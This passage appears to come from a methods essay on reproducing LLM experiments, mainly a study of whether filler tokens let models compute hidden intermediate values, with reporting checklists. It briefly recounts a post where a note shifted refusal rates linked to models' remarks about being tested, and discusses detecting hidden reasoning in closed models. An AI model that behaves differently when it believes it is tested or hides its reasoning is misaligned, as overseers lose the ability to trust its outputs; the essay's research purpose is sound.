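The post is most useful for showing that its earlier results failed or weakened on new samples. The author had attributed a 22-point rise in a Qwen model's refusals to the model's written remarks about being tested, but this explanation failed on a fresh, preregistered sample. The note had first made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse 34 points less often, but in two later samples the drop was only 6 to 7 points. The author attributes the smaller drop to a broader mix of prompts, and regression to the mean may have contributed.

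In the last sample, the note raised refusals by 5.4 points in Qwen and lowered them by 6.7 in Opus. The average of the two changes would be close to zero, so a study needs to report each model's results separately.

The author then tested the note's three clauses one at a time and found no significant effect of any of them. If about 15% of the replies changed, a test with 297 prompts would reliably detect only effects of about six points or more. If each clause contributed a third of the total effect, its effect would have been far too small to detect. The same problem would arise in the filler study if a researcher split the announcement into "there is a count" and "it gives you extra space".

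### What outputs alone can show

Many of the models with the largest gains are closed, so outside researchers can't read or alter their hidden states. If such a model scored four points higher with filler between the question and the answer than with filler before the question, and did so in nearly all of the paraphrases without the prompt announcing the filler, this would be good evidence against explanations based on length, the filler's words, the solved examples or a gap before the answer. Computation at the filler positions would then be the leading explanation.

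One other explanation would remain, which is that two copies of a question might help more when something separates them, even if the model computes nothing over the separator. Researchers can't test this in a closed model, because any text after the first copy could also give the model room to compute. In an open model, they could prevent the computation over the filler from using the question and check whether the four points disappear.

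The result also wouldn't identify the intermediate values. A partial test for these, using only outputs, is to look for errors that carry over from one question to another. For example, if a model consistently gives Mozart's age at death as 39 instead of 35, and answers 79 when asked for that age plus 40, its second answer probably depends on the 39. The 79 would be scored as wrong, but over many facts such errors would be evidence that the model recalls a value and then adds to it.

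If filler made these matching errors more common, it would be improving how the model combines values and not just making right answers more likely. The test still couldn't show where in the prompt the model did the addition, and it works only for facts on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Closed services may also run reasoning that they don't display. The researcher should therefore record the response time and billed output tokens for each reply. If filler raises either when the visible reply is a single number, the gain may come from hidden written reasoning.

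A null result is less informative, because a model can reason implicitly without benefiting from filler. If the interval for the gain runs from −1 to +1 points, the study can rule out a useful gain for that model, task and layout, but it can't rule out implicit reasoning.

### What others need to check the result

Names of conditions such as "filler, announced" aren't enough to repeat a study. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) sets a high standard by printing all its templates exactly as used, with a digital fingerprint of each that readers can check against the run log. It also limits its findings to the wordings it tested.

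*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that an early version of its prompts mistakenly left out the spaces between some sentences and didn't state that the chance of winning was 50%. Most of the models could be rerun with corrected prompts, but the provider had withdrawn the only base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The paper therefore keeps that model's old results and labels them as preliminary.

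A similar problem came up in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-evaluates a paper about how alike different models' writing is. The original paper gives two wordings of its main prompt, one asking for a metaphor "about" time and the other for one "involving" time. The re-evaluation compared the wordings on thirteen of its fifteen models, because providers had retired the other two. Most measures were close between the two wordings, but variety across the models as a group was somewhat higher with "involving".

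For the filler study, a full report would include:

- The exact model version, the provider, the dates of the runs, the sampling settings, and any compression of an open model's weights.
- Every prompt in full, including the system prompt, the solved examples and the spacing.
- The length of the filler in tokens. Brauer and colleagues count the dots or numbers they added, and in their models a number such as "5" takes two tokens while a dot takes one.
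- For each comparison, the number of questions that were right under both prompts, wrong under both, and changed in each direction. Two accuracy scores aren't enough to calculate a paired test.
- Results for every paraphrase and condition, with the number of rejected replies in each.
- The pilot runs, the preregistered plan and any departures from it.
- The questions, the scoring program and the raw replies.

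Vaccaro recommends archiving the complete inputs and outputs, especially for closed models, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A rerun may then give different results even if the original study was sound, and the saved replies will be the only way to check the original scoring and analysis.
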